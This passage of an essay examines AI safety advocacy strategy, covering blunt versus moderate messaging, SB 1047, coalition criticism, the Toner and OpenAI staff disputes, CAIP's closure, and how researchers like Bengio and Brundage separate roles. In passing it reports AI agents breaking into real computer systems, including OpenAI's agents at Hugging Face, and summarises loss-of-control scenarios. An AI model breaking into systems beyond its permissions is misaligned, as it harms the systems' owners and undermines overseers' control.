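Some evidence for a moderate message comes from the failure of a California bill. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include tougher rules. One of the drafters, a friend he doesn't name, concluded from the veto that this advice was "dead wrong". The friend thought the bill was already slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a little weaker.

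Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* in February 2025 that politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it and heard their warnings along with the explanations. By 2025, he argues, politicians thought they understood AI and could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so the experts no longer looked neutral. Wasil's friendly reception in Congress may therefore be a poor guide to how a visitor would be received now.

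Leicht also thinks that AI safety lacks the usual sources of political power. Voters approve of it in polls but rank other issues far higher. No party had adopted it, but Republicans associated it with Democrats closely enough to oppose it. Congress quietly passes many uncontroversial measures with votes from both parties, but this only works for policies that carry little political risk, and AI safety's main demands are risky because they could slow economic growth or seem to help China.

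Some of this is out of date, because many Democrats in Congress took up the issue after the warnings of September 2026. His point about priorities held up better, since few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in mid-2026.

Leicht thinks campaigners would have to give up some of what they want, rather than just find gentler words. He thinks renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody if the policies stayed the same, because politicians "aren't that stupid". Like Soares, who complains about fishiness, he believes politicians notice when a message doesn't match a proposal. Soares would fix the mismatch by asking for more, whereas Leicht would have campaigners want less, or at least something different.

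A college student who had talked to congressional staffers argued in 2026 that good arguments help spread an idea but that votes depend on trust, timing and allies. The student said lawmakers hear from so many people with hidden motives that they rely on those they already know. The main example was Senator Blackburn's change of mind over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The student recommended earning politicians' trust by helping them with problems they already care about, such as deepfakes and online safety.

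The moratorium vote is probably the best evidence for moderation, since it changed what Congress did. But it doesn't show that anyone should hide their main concern. The children's safety groups that wrote to Blackburn were sincerely worried about online harms, and people who fear extinction gained from the result without pretending to be child-safety campaigners.

Pretending has its own risks. Before ControlAI turned to superintelligence, it campaigned against deepfakes. A critic later accused it of exaggerating the problem and guessed that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that the campaign had been misleading. A lawmaker with the same suspicion might have stopped taking ControlAI's calls without saying why.

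Campaigners can change how much they ask for over time. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests pursuing what is feasible now while preparing stronger proposals for when politicians become more concerned, for instance after an AI accident. Politicians were more concerned in September 2026, and people with a bill ready could use that moment.

### Which approach keeps the speaker accurate?

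In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a different argument for moderation, based on its effect on the speaker. He calls people radicals if they campaign for costly restrictions on AI, and moderates if they look for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt. He is a moderate in this sense, and spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI. They notice when his arguments are weak, keep listening however many caveats he adds, and often teach him something. A radical mostly addresses politicians and the public, who seldom know enough to catch a mistake and are more likely to respond to confidence.

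Shlegeris doesn't claim that moderates are right about strategy, and he accepts that people who work with AI companies can become too friendly to them. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that moderates are selected for believing things that sound reasonable. He cited a forecast of human-level AI by about 2050 and an estimate of a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, both of which had seemed sober to moderates. Another commenter replied that this confused moderate beliefs with moderate strategies. Someone can think doom is likely and still ask a company to improve its monitoring. Yudkowsky had also misdescribed part of the 5 per cent estimate, and he accepted the correction when other commenters pointed out the error. Shlegeris had described roughly this benefit of having an informed audience.

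This bears only indirectly on lawmakers. A moderate who lobbies Congress has the same uninformed audience as a radical, and a false claim about biological weapons is as likely to go unnoticed as one about superintelligence. Shlegeris says that pushing for small changes in government can bring many of the same benefits, because officials know their own agencies well and will object in detail. That is plausible for an official who would have to run the new policy, but less so for a senator who has only half an hour. Anyone who briefs legislators, bluntly or otherwise, probably needs to find informed critics elsewhere.

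### Why the SB 1047 veto fits both theories

Soares accepted the facts of his friend's account of SB 1047 but drew the opposite lesson. In his view, the legislature removed what little force the bill had, and politicians then saw it as regulation of an ordinary industry. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had warned of falling behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. Neither was arguing about extinction, so Soares concluded that the message had not reached them. But a politician can understand a claim about extinction, disbelieve it, and talk about China because voters care about it.

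Soares recognised that the veto could not settle the matter. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(veto | moderate theory) / P(veto | blunt theory)

where P(veto | moderate theory) is the chance of a veto if the friend is right that weaker bills do better, and P(veto | blunt theory) is the chance if Soares is right. Suppose each theory made a veto 70 per cent likely. The ratio is then 1, and a friend who began by favouring the moderate theory at 4 to 1 should still favour it at 4 to 1 afterwards. Each of them felt that the veto had proved them right, but it should have left both exactly where they were.

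Newsom's stated reason for the veto matches neither theory very well. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill from the same state senator, which mainly requires AI companies to be open about their safety practices. This supports the friend's prediction that a weaker bill might pass, but it isn't decisive, because other things had changed and Newsom had since commissioned an expert report on AI. Soares could also answer that such a mild law does little to prevent extinction.

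The friend did shift their position slightly, for another reason. After seeing who had endorsed the book, they told Soares that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but added that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

### A comparison that could separate them

The two theories do disagree about what would happen if campaigners changed the warning and the request independently:

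| Briefing | If moderation works better | If Soares is right |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with a request for a ban | Worst result | Best result |
| Extinction, with a request for safety reports | Middling result | Poor result, because the request doesn't fit the warning |
| Cyberattacks, with a request for safety reports | Best result | Poor result, because the real danger never comes up |

A campaign could assign lawmakers to these briefings at random and record what they did afterwards. A trial that split 160 lawmakers between two briefings would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 21 percentage points or more, such as 48.5 per cent signing after one and 27 per cent after the other. Detecting a 13.5-point difference with the same reliability would take more than 400 lawmakers. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group had briefed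 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026, so a trial on that scale would be difficult but not unrealistic.

Signatures would be a poor outcome to measure, for the reasons ControlAI's critics give. It would be better to measure whether a lawmaker raised the subject unprompted six months later, sponsored a bill or voted against their party. Lawmakers also talk to each other, so someone given the cyberattack briefing might hear about extinction from a colleague.

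ControlAI's staff could hardly give a briefing that left out extinction, since Alfour considers that dishonest. They could instead give every lawmaker the whole message but tell half of them about cyberattacks first. To test the effect of leaving extinction out, they would need a partner organisation whose staff sincerely worried most about cyberattacks.

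## When does public criticism damage a policy coalition?

Soares, Leicht and Shlegeris all want AI development to go safely, and each has published an essay arguing that people on their own side are going about it wrongly. Alfour has gone further and called some of those people dishonest. Researchers see public criticism of colleagues as a service. If Ben finds an error in Asha's paper and says so in print, other researchers can avoid building on the error, and the two may still write their next paper together.

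Suppose instead that Asha and Ben work for groups that support the same bill, and Ben thinks its testing requirement is badly drafted. If he says so in a blog post, the bill's opponents will quote him rather than their own lobbyists. Legislative aides who see the quote have little time to find out whether he is right. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, estimated that the average congressional staffer can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. An aide with so little time will probably report that the experts disagree and that the office can wait. The sponsor's staff may also stop sending Ben drafts, and he would then lose his chance to fix the requirement.

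### What an aide learns from an ally

An ally's criticism does more damage than an opponent's because it is more informative. Suppose an aide thinks a bill has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and then hears one of the comments below. The percentages are invented.

| What the aide hears | Chance of this if the bill is good | Chance of this if the bill is bad | Aide's new credence that the bill is good |
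|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent attacks the bill | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| An ally who speaks freely attacks it | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| An ally who speaks freely praises it | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| An ally who keeps to message discipline praises it | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Opponents attack nearly everything, so the aide learns almost nothing from them. A coalition can prevent the damage in the second row by persuading its members to keep their criticisms private, but outsiders then learn almost nothing from its endorsements, because they can't tell whether members agree or are just staying in line. On these figures, ten independent endorsements from allies who stay in line would raise the aide's credence to only 60 per cent, which is less than one endorsement from an ally who speaks freely would. If members keep quiet, nobody outside the coalition hears about the badly drafted requirement either.

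Real aides may be less sceptical and just count the endorsers. A former CAIP employee cited research suggesting that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more co-sponsors.

Private criticism avoids some of this damage. In three cases, congressional offices accepted changes that CAIP's staff proposed to draft legislation, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. A public attack on the same drafts might have made the offices defend them. But private criticism doesn't inform aides in other offices, who see only the final bill and the list of supporters.

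Plenty of public criticism does no visible harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes their community was making. They mainly complained that it was too insular and argued too theoretically. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared leading AI companies to oil companies founded by people who were very worried about climate change. These remarks were harsh, but they were about a whole field, so an opponent would have had trouble using them against a particular bill.

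### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner was on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. That month she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. They asked how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, and recommended "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. Their three case studies covered military AI, governments' commitments to democratic values, and companies that develop language models. The third compared OpenAI with its rival Anthropic.

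OpenAI had published a "system card" on the risks of its GPT-4 model. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card by making competitors rush, and that Google had created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and how easily users could get round its safety controls.

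Toner and her co-authors judged Anthropic more favorably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product, and they said this showed its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". They thought the revenue it gave up made its safety promises more credible.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner. Futurism quotes an email, first reported by the New York Times, in which he wrote, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Altman had a point about the weight of her criticism, since a regulator expects complaints about OpenAI from its rivals but not from its directors. But there is no public sign that the commission used the paper.

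Some of her fellow directors disliked the article too. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when it was published, testified under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he considered the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and at one point supported removing her. By the time he testified, he remembered that she had praised Anthropic but not what she had criticised.

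Sutskever, who objected to Toner's paper, had himself written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. His criticism was far more serious than anything in Toner's paper, so he probably objected to the paper because its criticism was public.

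Toner says the paper mattered mainly because of what Altman did next. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. The board fired him in November, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Toner left the board. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that she said the dispute was about trust, not AI safety. She has also said that the press made too much of the paper.

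Willison (2023) quotes a more cynical theory from the writer Gwern, who thought Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to remove Toner. Her removal would have given him a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint sympathetic directors. If Gwern is right, the paper did OpenAI little harm, but even mild public criticism can give someone who already wants the critic gone a respectable reason to remove them.

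People who followed the dispute online disagreed about whether the OpenAI director had broken a norm by criticising the company in her paper. One commenter could not imagine any board tolerating public criticism from a member. Others replied that legislators don't resign whenever they lose a vote, and that nobody will believe a researcher's praise of an organisation she may not criticise. A paper by an OpenAI director that praised OpenAI and criticised Anthropic would have persuaded very few people. By her paper's definition, criticising OpenAI was the more credible signal because it was costly.

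### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

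The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said "talking to METR" was his job and nobody had told him what he had done wrong. Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

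OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its work required a high degree of trust, but did not specify what the researchers had disclosed. Without that detail, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being too frank with an investigator. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. That fits the known facts better than a dispute about public dissent, because the three criticised OpenAI publicly only after they were dismissed, and neither side says that public criticism was the reason.

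The case matters for private criticism, which is supposed to be safer than public criticism. An outside evaluator can examine a company's mistakes without publishing every detail, but it depends on staff to tell it where to look, especially when its access is as limited as METR's was. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell METR as little as possible.

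### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and promoted a licensing system for advanced AI in which independent auditors would test the models. After it closed, its former staff published long criticisms of CAIP and of the people who fund AI safety work.

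The executive director estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers because good policies don't spread by themselves. He also criticised by name a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy who had written in 2023 that he "tentatively" thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome. The executive director thought that by 2025 the evidence warranted firm support. "Tentatively" is appropriate in a research paper, but an advocate who uses it in a meeting with a senator's aide is in effect telling the aide that the policy can wait.

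Another former employee complained that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. The employee also acknowledged that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff had disagreed about its direction. Two of its founding team left early. The employee wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP's work made any difference.

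People who knew the funders read the employee's draft and said that CAIP's own shortcomings explained most of its trouble raising money. In the published version, the employee gave those shortcomings more weight and no longer claimed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, arguing instead that they set too high a standard for it. Funders seemed to worry mainly that a weak group would use up lawmakers' time or make AI safety a partisan issue. The employee answered that AI was becoming a political issue anyway and that CAIP had deliberately worked with both parties.

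A similar exchange concerned President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The executive director argued that other advocates had been careless to support an order with no Republican backing. He said it would do little to reduce catastrophic risks and had made later legislation harder to pass. A commenter conceded that the director might be right, but said the order had drawn more attention to safety testing inside AI companies.

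This was organised scepticism in a policy movement, and it produced better-supported claims. The critics also risked unusually little. CAIP had no bill to protect and no grant to lose, while staff at a surviving group with the same funders would have had to think harder before writing such a post. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic before he criticised it, and OpenAI's three researchers had already lost their jobs when they published their letter. Critics often speak most freely after they have lost their access, when they can no longer help carry out their own advice. Toner was an exception because she published while she still had a vote.

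### Allies with other reasons

Many potential allies against AI companies worry about losing their jobs, what chatbots tell their children, or the data centre planned behind the local school, and not much about extinction. Transformer's article argues that the AI safety movement needs these people. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, while an industry-backed political fund had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that the people AI affects most directly will fight hardest. He also warned that if the safety community avoids politics, "its concerns will be left out".

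Leicht takes nearly the opposite view. He fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction risk, and that the policies that draw crowds are often poor. He thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Transformer responds that in a 2025 poll, extinction already came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

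The vote against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws supports McCoy, since children's safety groups helped to win it. But its opponents only had to agree on a no. A coalition that wants a new law also has to agree on what to accept when a company offers a compromise. If Asha joined one, she might face offers like these:

| Partner's main concern | Demand they might share with Asha | Offer that might satisfy the partner but not Asha |
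|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and water | A halt to new data centres | The company pays for its own power and water supply |
| Children's safety | Legal liability for harm done by AI | Age checks and parental controls |
| Jobs | Slower release of AI agents | Pay protection and retraining |

Even people who share a political outlook can want the same policy for different reasons, or doubt that it will work. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the academic Holly Buck argues that a moratorium on data centres will change where AI is developed and who can use it, but will not halt its development. Aaron Regunberg, a progressive campaigner, replies that a moratorium is "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control of AI, and not the end goal. A neighbour who only wants a quiet street could support Regunberg's moratorium, then stop campaigning once the company chose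 another site. For Asha, a data centre that moves to a country with weaker rules might be worse than one she can see.

To keep these allies, Asha would have to leave less unsaid than many researchers fear. At a joint press conference, she doesn't need to announce that she ranks extinction above electricity bills, just as her partners don't need to announce the reverse. She also doesn't have to pretend that bills are her main worry, and she can answer truthfully if a reporter asks what her main worry is.

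Staying silent about a false claim is harder for Asha. Suppose a partner's leaflet gives a figure for a data centre's water use that she knows is ten times too high. She can tell the partner privately and keep her name off the leaflet until someone corrects it. If she signs it anyway, she vouches for the figure, and a company lobbyist who finds the error can use it to discredit what she says about AI. If the partner won't correct it and lawmakers begin to rely on it, she should probably correct it in public, even if that ends the alliance. Much of what she brings to the coalition is her expertise, which is of little use if she endorses numbers she knows are wrong.

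She should also tell her partners early which compromises she would refuse. They may dislike her limits, but they will be more upset if they first learn of them on the day a company makes an offer.

Sometimes a coalition has to criticise one of its own in public to survive. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The centre publicly distanced itself from the remark, and Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the group's public chat forum. Silence would have let opponents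 claim that the whole movement approved of violence.

Party politics makes broad alliances harder to manage. One reader of Transformer's article, who also wants to stop the AI race, objected that its strategies could make AI safety a left-wing cause. The reader argued that a purely left-wing movement would not influence a right-wing administration, and thought mass unemployment and extinction could both alarm populist conservatives if campaigners described them in terms of conservatives' priorities. Asha could do that honestly by giving both audiences the same facts. She would have more trouble if her left-wing partners wanted her to attack the Republicans whose votes she needed.

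## How do people who move between the two fields manage the conflict?

Asha can avoid a quarrel with her allies by telling them early which compromises she would refuse. Researchers who take policy jobs can similarly agree with a new employer on what they may publish and say. Others speak in two separate capacities, keep a research post to go back to, or leave an employer so that they can speak freely. All of these arrangements require giving up something, usually time, access or influence.

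### Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio practises role separation, which means keeping official statements and personal views apart by venue, authorship or time. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. According to a disclaimer, the contents don't necessarily represent Bengio's views, although he has ultimate responsibility for them.

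This restraint lets people who disagree about policy work on the same document. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Kapoor was a writer, even though Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates like Hinton's. A report that recommended licences for AI developers would probably have lost some contributors or governments.

The drawback is clearest in the section on loss of control, which covers scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and his co-authors give no probability. They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they could be, up to human extinction. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave,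 and where people will deploy them.

A minister can learn from this what the experts disagree about, but not how many are on each side, because "some experts" could mean any number. The section also leaves the policy choice to the reader, noting that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure could sacrifice benefits and that allowing it in could increase the danger.

Bengio is much less restrained under his own name. On 23 September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and their severity "extraordinary", but gave no odds (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A week earlier, The Korea Times had published an even blunter warning from him in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

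The disclaimer makes it hard for an outsider to tell why these statements differ from the February report. He may have held back as chair and said in September what he already believed in February. Or he may have changed his mind, since the report covered evidence published before December 2025 and the speech came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems.

Audiences can also miss a change of role. When Transformer interviewed Yoshua Bengio in February, the reporter noted when he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair of the International AI Safety Report, for instance when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. But the headline gave only his name and a quotation, "The ball is in policymakers' hands", and the line beneath it introduced him as the report's chair.

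He has since become co-chair of a second scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that he joined a public call for regulation in October. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI and has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero works on AI that predicts without acting on its own, which the safety report mentions as a possible safeguard. The report's list of contributors gives his LawZero affiliation, so readers can take this connection into account.

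Few researchers could combine official work with advocacy as Bengio does. His official statements are backed by a report with more than a hundred expert contributors, so their authority doesn't depend on his neutrality, and no minister can discipline him for a speech. A tester at UK AISI who campaigned for a licensing law at weekends would soon have to choose between the job and the campaign.

### Terms to settle before joining

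Most people who join a government have one employer and speak publicly only with its permission. The best time for them to get answers in writing is before they accept the job, when they have the most bargaining power.

| Subject | What to settle in writing | What the employer usually can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Which work the researcher may publish, who reviews it, and by when | Release of classified material or a company's trade secrets |
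| Outside speaking | Whether the researcher may speak in their own name, and with what disclaimer | Permission to take fees for talks about official work |
| Funding and shares | What the researcher must disclose and what they must sell | A general exemption from conflict-of-interest law |
| Recusal | Which companies' cases the researcher must avoid, for how long, and who takes them over | That critics will be satisfied |

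A right to publish gives researchers little protection unless reviewers have a deadline, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper can block it by not answering. Universities that take research money from companies commonly give the sponsor a month or two to check a draft for trade secrets, but no veto. A government agency is unlikely to let a paper be published just because the reviewer missed the deadline, but it might agree that a named official will approve the paper or explain the refusal within, say, 60 days. Even that would not have protected CAISI's staff in June 2026, because the reported order to stop publishing came from the White House, far above anyone who could have signed such an agreement.

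The US government's standards of conduct already allow some role separation in outside speaking and publishing. Federal employees generally can't accept outside pay for writing or speaking that relates to their official duties. But they may put their official title on an article in a scientific journal if it carries a prominent disclaimer that the views aren't necessarily the agency's. This provision helps a researcher publishing a paper more than one with a large following on X. It would be of little use to White House staff, who have to stick to the administration's positions.

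The rules on money are stricter. It is a crime for a federal official to take a substantial part in a matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Small holdings of listed shares are exempt. A researcher with a large stake in Anthropic would therefore have to sell it or take no part in CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models, and one who hoped to return to OpenAI would have to stop working on OpenAI's cases once job talks began. An official who has to sell can often postpone the tax on the gains. Recusal can also deprive the agency of expertise, since it may have hired the researcher for their knowledge of the company they now have to avoid.

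A written list of what OpenAI's staff were allowed to tell METR would have helped whichever side was right about the three dismissals in October, although written terms don't prevent every dispute.

### Rob Reich's temporary post

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, on the same day as Christiano. Reich (2025) says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Congress had never funded the institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, and Stanford lent him at its own expense, much as Horizon paid for its fellows.

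A professor on loan can give unwelcome advice at little risk, because the worst a minister or cabinet secretary can do is send him back to his university. Reich left on 17 January 2025, after about nine months and just before the administration changed. He had seriously considered staying, but he had used his sabbatical for the job and wanted the remaining months for his own projects, and he didn't know what would happen to the institute. A permanent official with the same doubts would have had to give up a salary to leave.

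By March he was speaking frankly to an audience of AI safety researchers. He called AI development "highly immature" as a profession and said he meant this partly as an insult. He contrasted it with biology, where other scientists shut out a Chinese researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos. He said he was still waiting for someone to name an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm without breaking the law.

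He also discussed whether the international network of AI safety institutes, which he had helped to launch, should admit China. He said a network based on democracy and human rights would exclude China, while one based on open science would admit any government. He described these as "my own views here, not the official views" of the institute. He thought democracies needed some public scientific bodies that were partly protected from partisan politics. A serving official would have found it hard to say all this in public while American diplomats were still working out their position.

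The main drawback of a temporary post is that people leave soon after they have learned how the place works. In March 2025 Reich said he had his "fingers crossed" for the institute, but he no longer had any part in its decisions. A loan of staff can also raise suspicions about whoever pays for it. Stanford is a less obvious target for suspicion than a funder that promotes a cause, though any large university has its own donors and research contracts.

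### Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, most recently as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. He gave three main reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

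Brundage complained about limits on publishing even though he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". Terms that suit a researcher at a small laboratory may not suit the same person once the laboratory is famous and every paper can become a news story. Anyone who negotiates terms before joining should probably also agree on a date to review them.

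His departure was much friendlier than Coxon's two years later. He thanked Sam Altman for comments on a draft of the post and advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He also wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. He thought safety and security work was often best done inside a company, while policy research more often belonged outside. He noted that people tended to dismiss industry warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype, and he hoped to be more convincing as an outsider. His concern seems justified, since many people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing in 2026.

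In return, Brundage gave up some of his inside knowledge of what the newest systems could do. He thought public information was enough to make the case for urgency. But the nonprofit he later co-founded, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), campaigns for outside auditors to get secure access to companies' private information. When AVERI launched in January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it wanted to help set standards for such audits but did not want to become an auditing business. A paper published with the launch proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough to support a treaty.

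In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, a policy researcher, avoids the disagreement over p(doom) by making a case for audits that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. He argues that people who think of AI as an ordinary technology like electricity should want outside checks because electrical products get them, and that people who think AI could kill everyone should want them even more.

Researchers who leave a company may still depend on others for support. OpenAI offered Brundage's new organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without reviewing its publications in advance. Even on these terms he hesitated, because accepting might reduce his independence or make others doubt it. By its launch, his organisation, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. It named its main donors and said that none provided a majority of its funding. They included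 an insurer that specialises in AI and sees auditing as a way to check compliance with its own standards, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Brundage had predicted that some people would use his connections to effective altruism to dismiss him, although he doesn't consider himself part of the movement.

### Four answers at a hearing

None of these arrangements covers what an official should do when a senator asks for a number. Maya, a hypothetical official, used to research alignment at an AI company and now advises the Commerce Department. In a blog post before she joined the department, she gave a 15 per cent chance that people would permanently lose control of AI by 2045. She thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone would build AI powerful enough for this to happen by then, and a 30 per cent chance of losing control if they did. While she is representing the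 department at a Senate hearing, a senator asks for her p(doom).

She can't honestly reply that she doesn't have one. She could decline to give it and state the department's position:

> "I'm here for the department, and it has no official estimate. Its position is that companies should let us test their most powerful models before release. I have my own view, but I can't give it while I'm speaking for the department."

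This is honest because she admits to having a view, and she clearly has the authority to say it. Under British guidance, civil servants at parliamentary committees should also keep to facts and explanations of government policy as far as possible. But Maya's figure is already public. If one of the senator's aides has found the blog post, the senator can read out "15 per cent" and leave out the rest.

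Alternatively, she could give the number with everything a listener needs to interpret it:

> "My personal estimate, which isn't the department's, is that there's about a 15 per cent chance people permanently lose control of AI by 2045. I think there's about a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds AI powerful enough for that by then, and I'd put the risk at 30 per cent if they do. Those last two figures are judgements, and well-informed people disagree with both."

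This answer gives the senator the most information about what she believes, and the senator can challenge either half of the calculation. But she has little authority to give it. US agencies normally clear their written testimony with the White House budget office, and that testimony is unlikely to include a personal forecast. She would need her superiors to agree beforehand that she could give her own view if asked.

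She could also describe what experts think:

> "Experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Some experts think losing control of AI is implausible, and others think it's likely enough to need attention now."

Maya has a right to say this as an official, and Pielke would call it a science arbiter's answer. It is accurate, but the senator asked what she thinks and may assume that she agrees with the survey's median, which is a third of her own figure. (The survey and her blog post also describe slightly different events.) She could prevent that misunderstanding by adding that she is more worried than the median researcher, though the senator would probably then ask how much more.

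Finally, she could say that the decision doesn't depend on her number:

> "Losing control of AI could be irreversible, and testing the most powerful models before release is a small burden by comparison. I'd recommend testing them, whether the risk was 1 per cent or 20, so I don't think you need my estimate to decide."

Bengio did something similar at the Security Council when he stressed how severe the risks were without giving odds. Maya's answer is honest as long as she is talking about testing. It would be misleading if she used it to support a long pause in AI development, because the case for a pause does depend on the size of the risk. Her answer is also a policy recommendation, so she can give it only if the department supports testing.

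A reporter with one line to fill could do the following with her answers:

| Maya's answer | Possible headline | What a reader would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | "AI adviser refuses to give senators her odds of doom" | Might think she is hiding a much higher figure |
| Gives her number | "15% chance AI wipes out humanity, says government adviser" | The event, the date and whose estimate it is |
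| Gives the range | "AI extinction risk could be 70%, Senate hears" | Takes the top of a range for a forecast |
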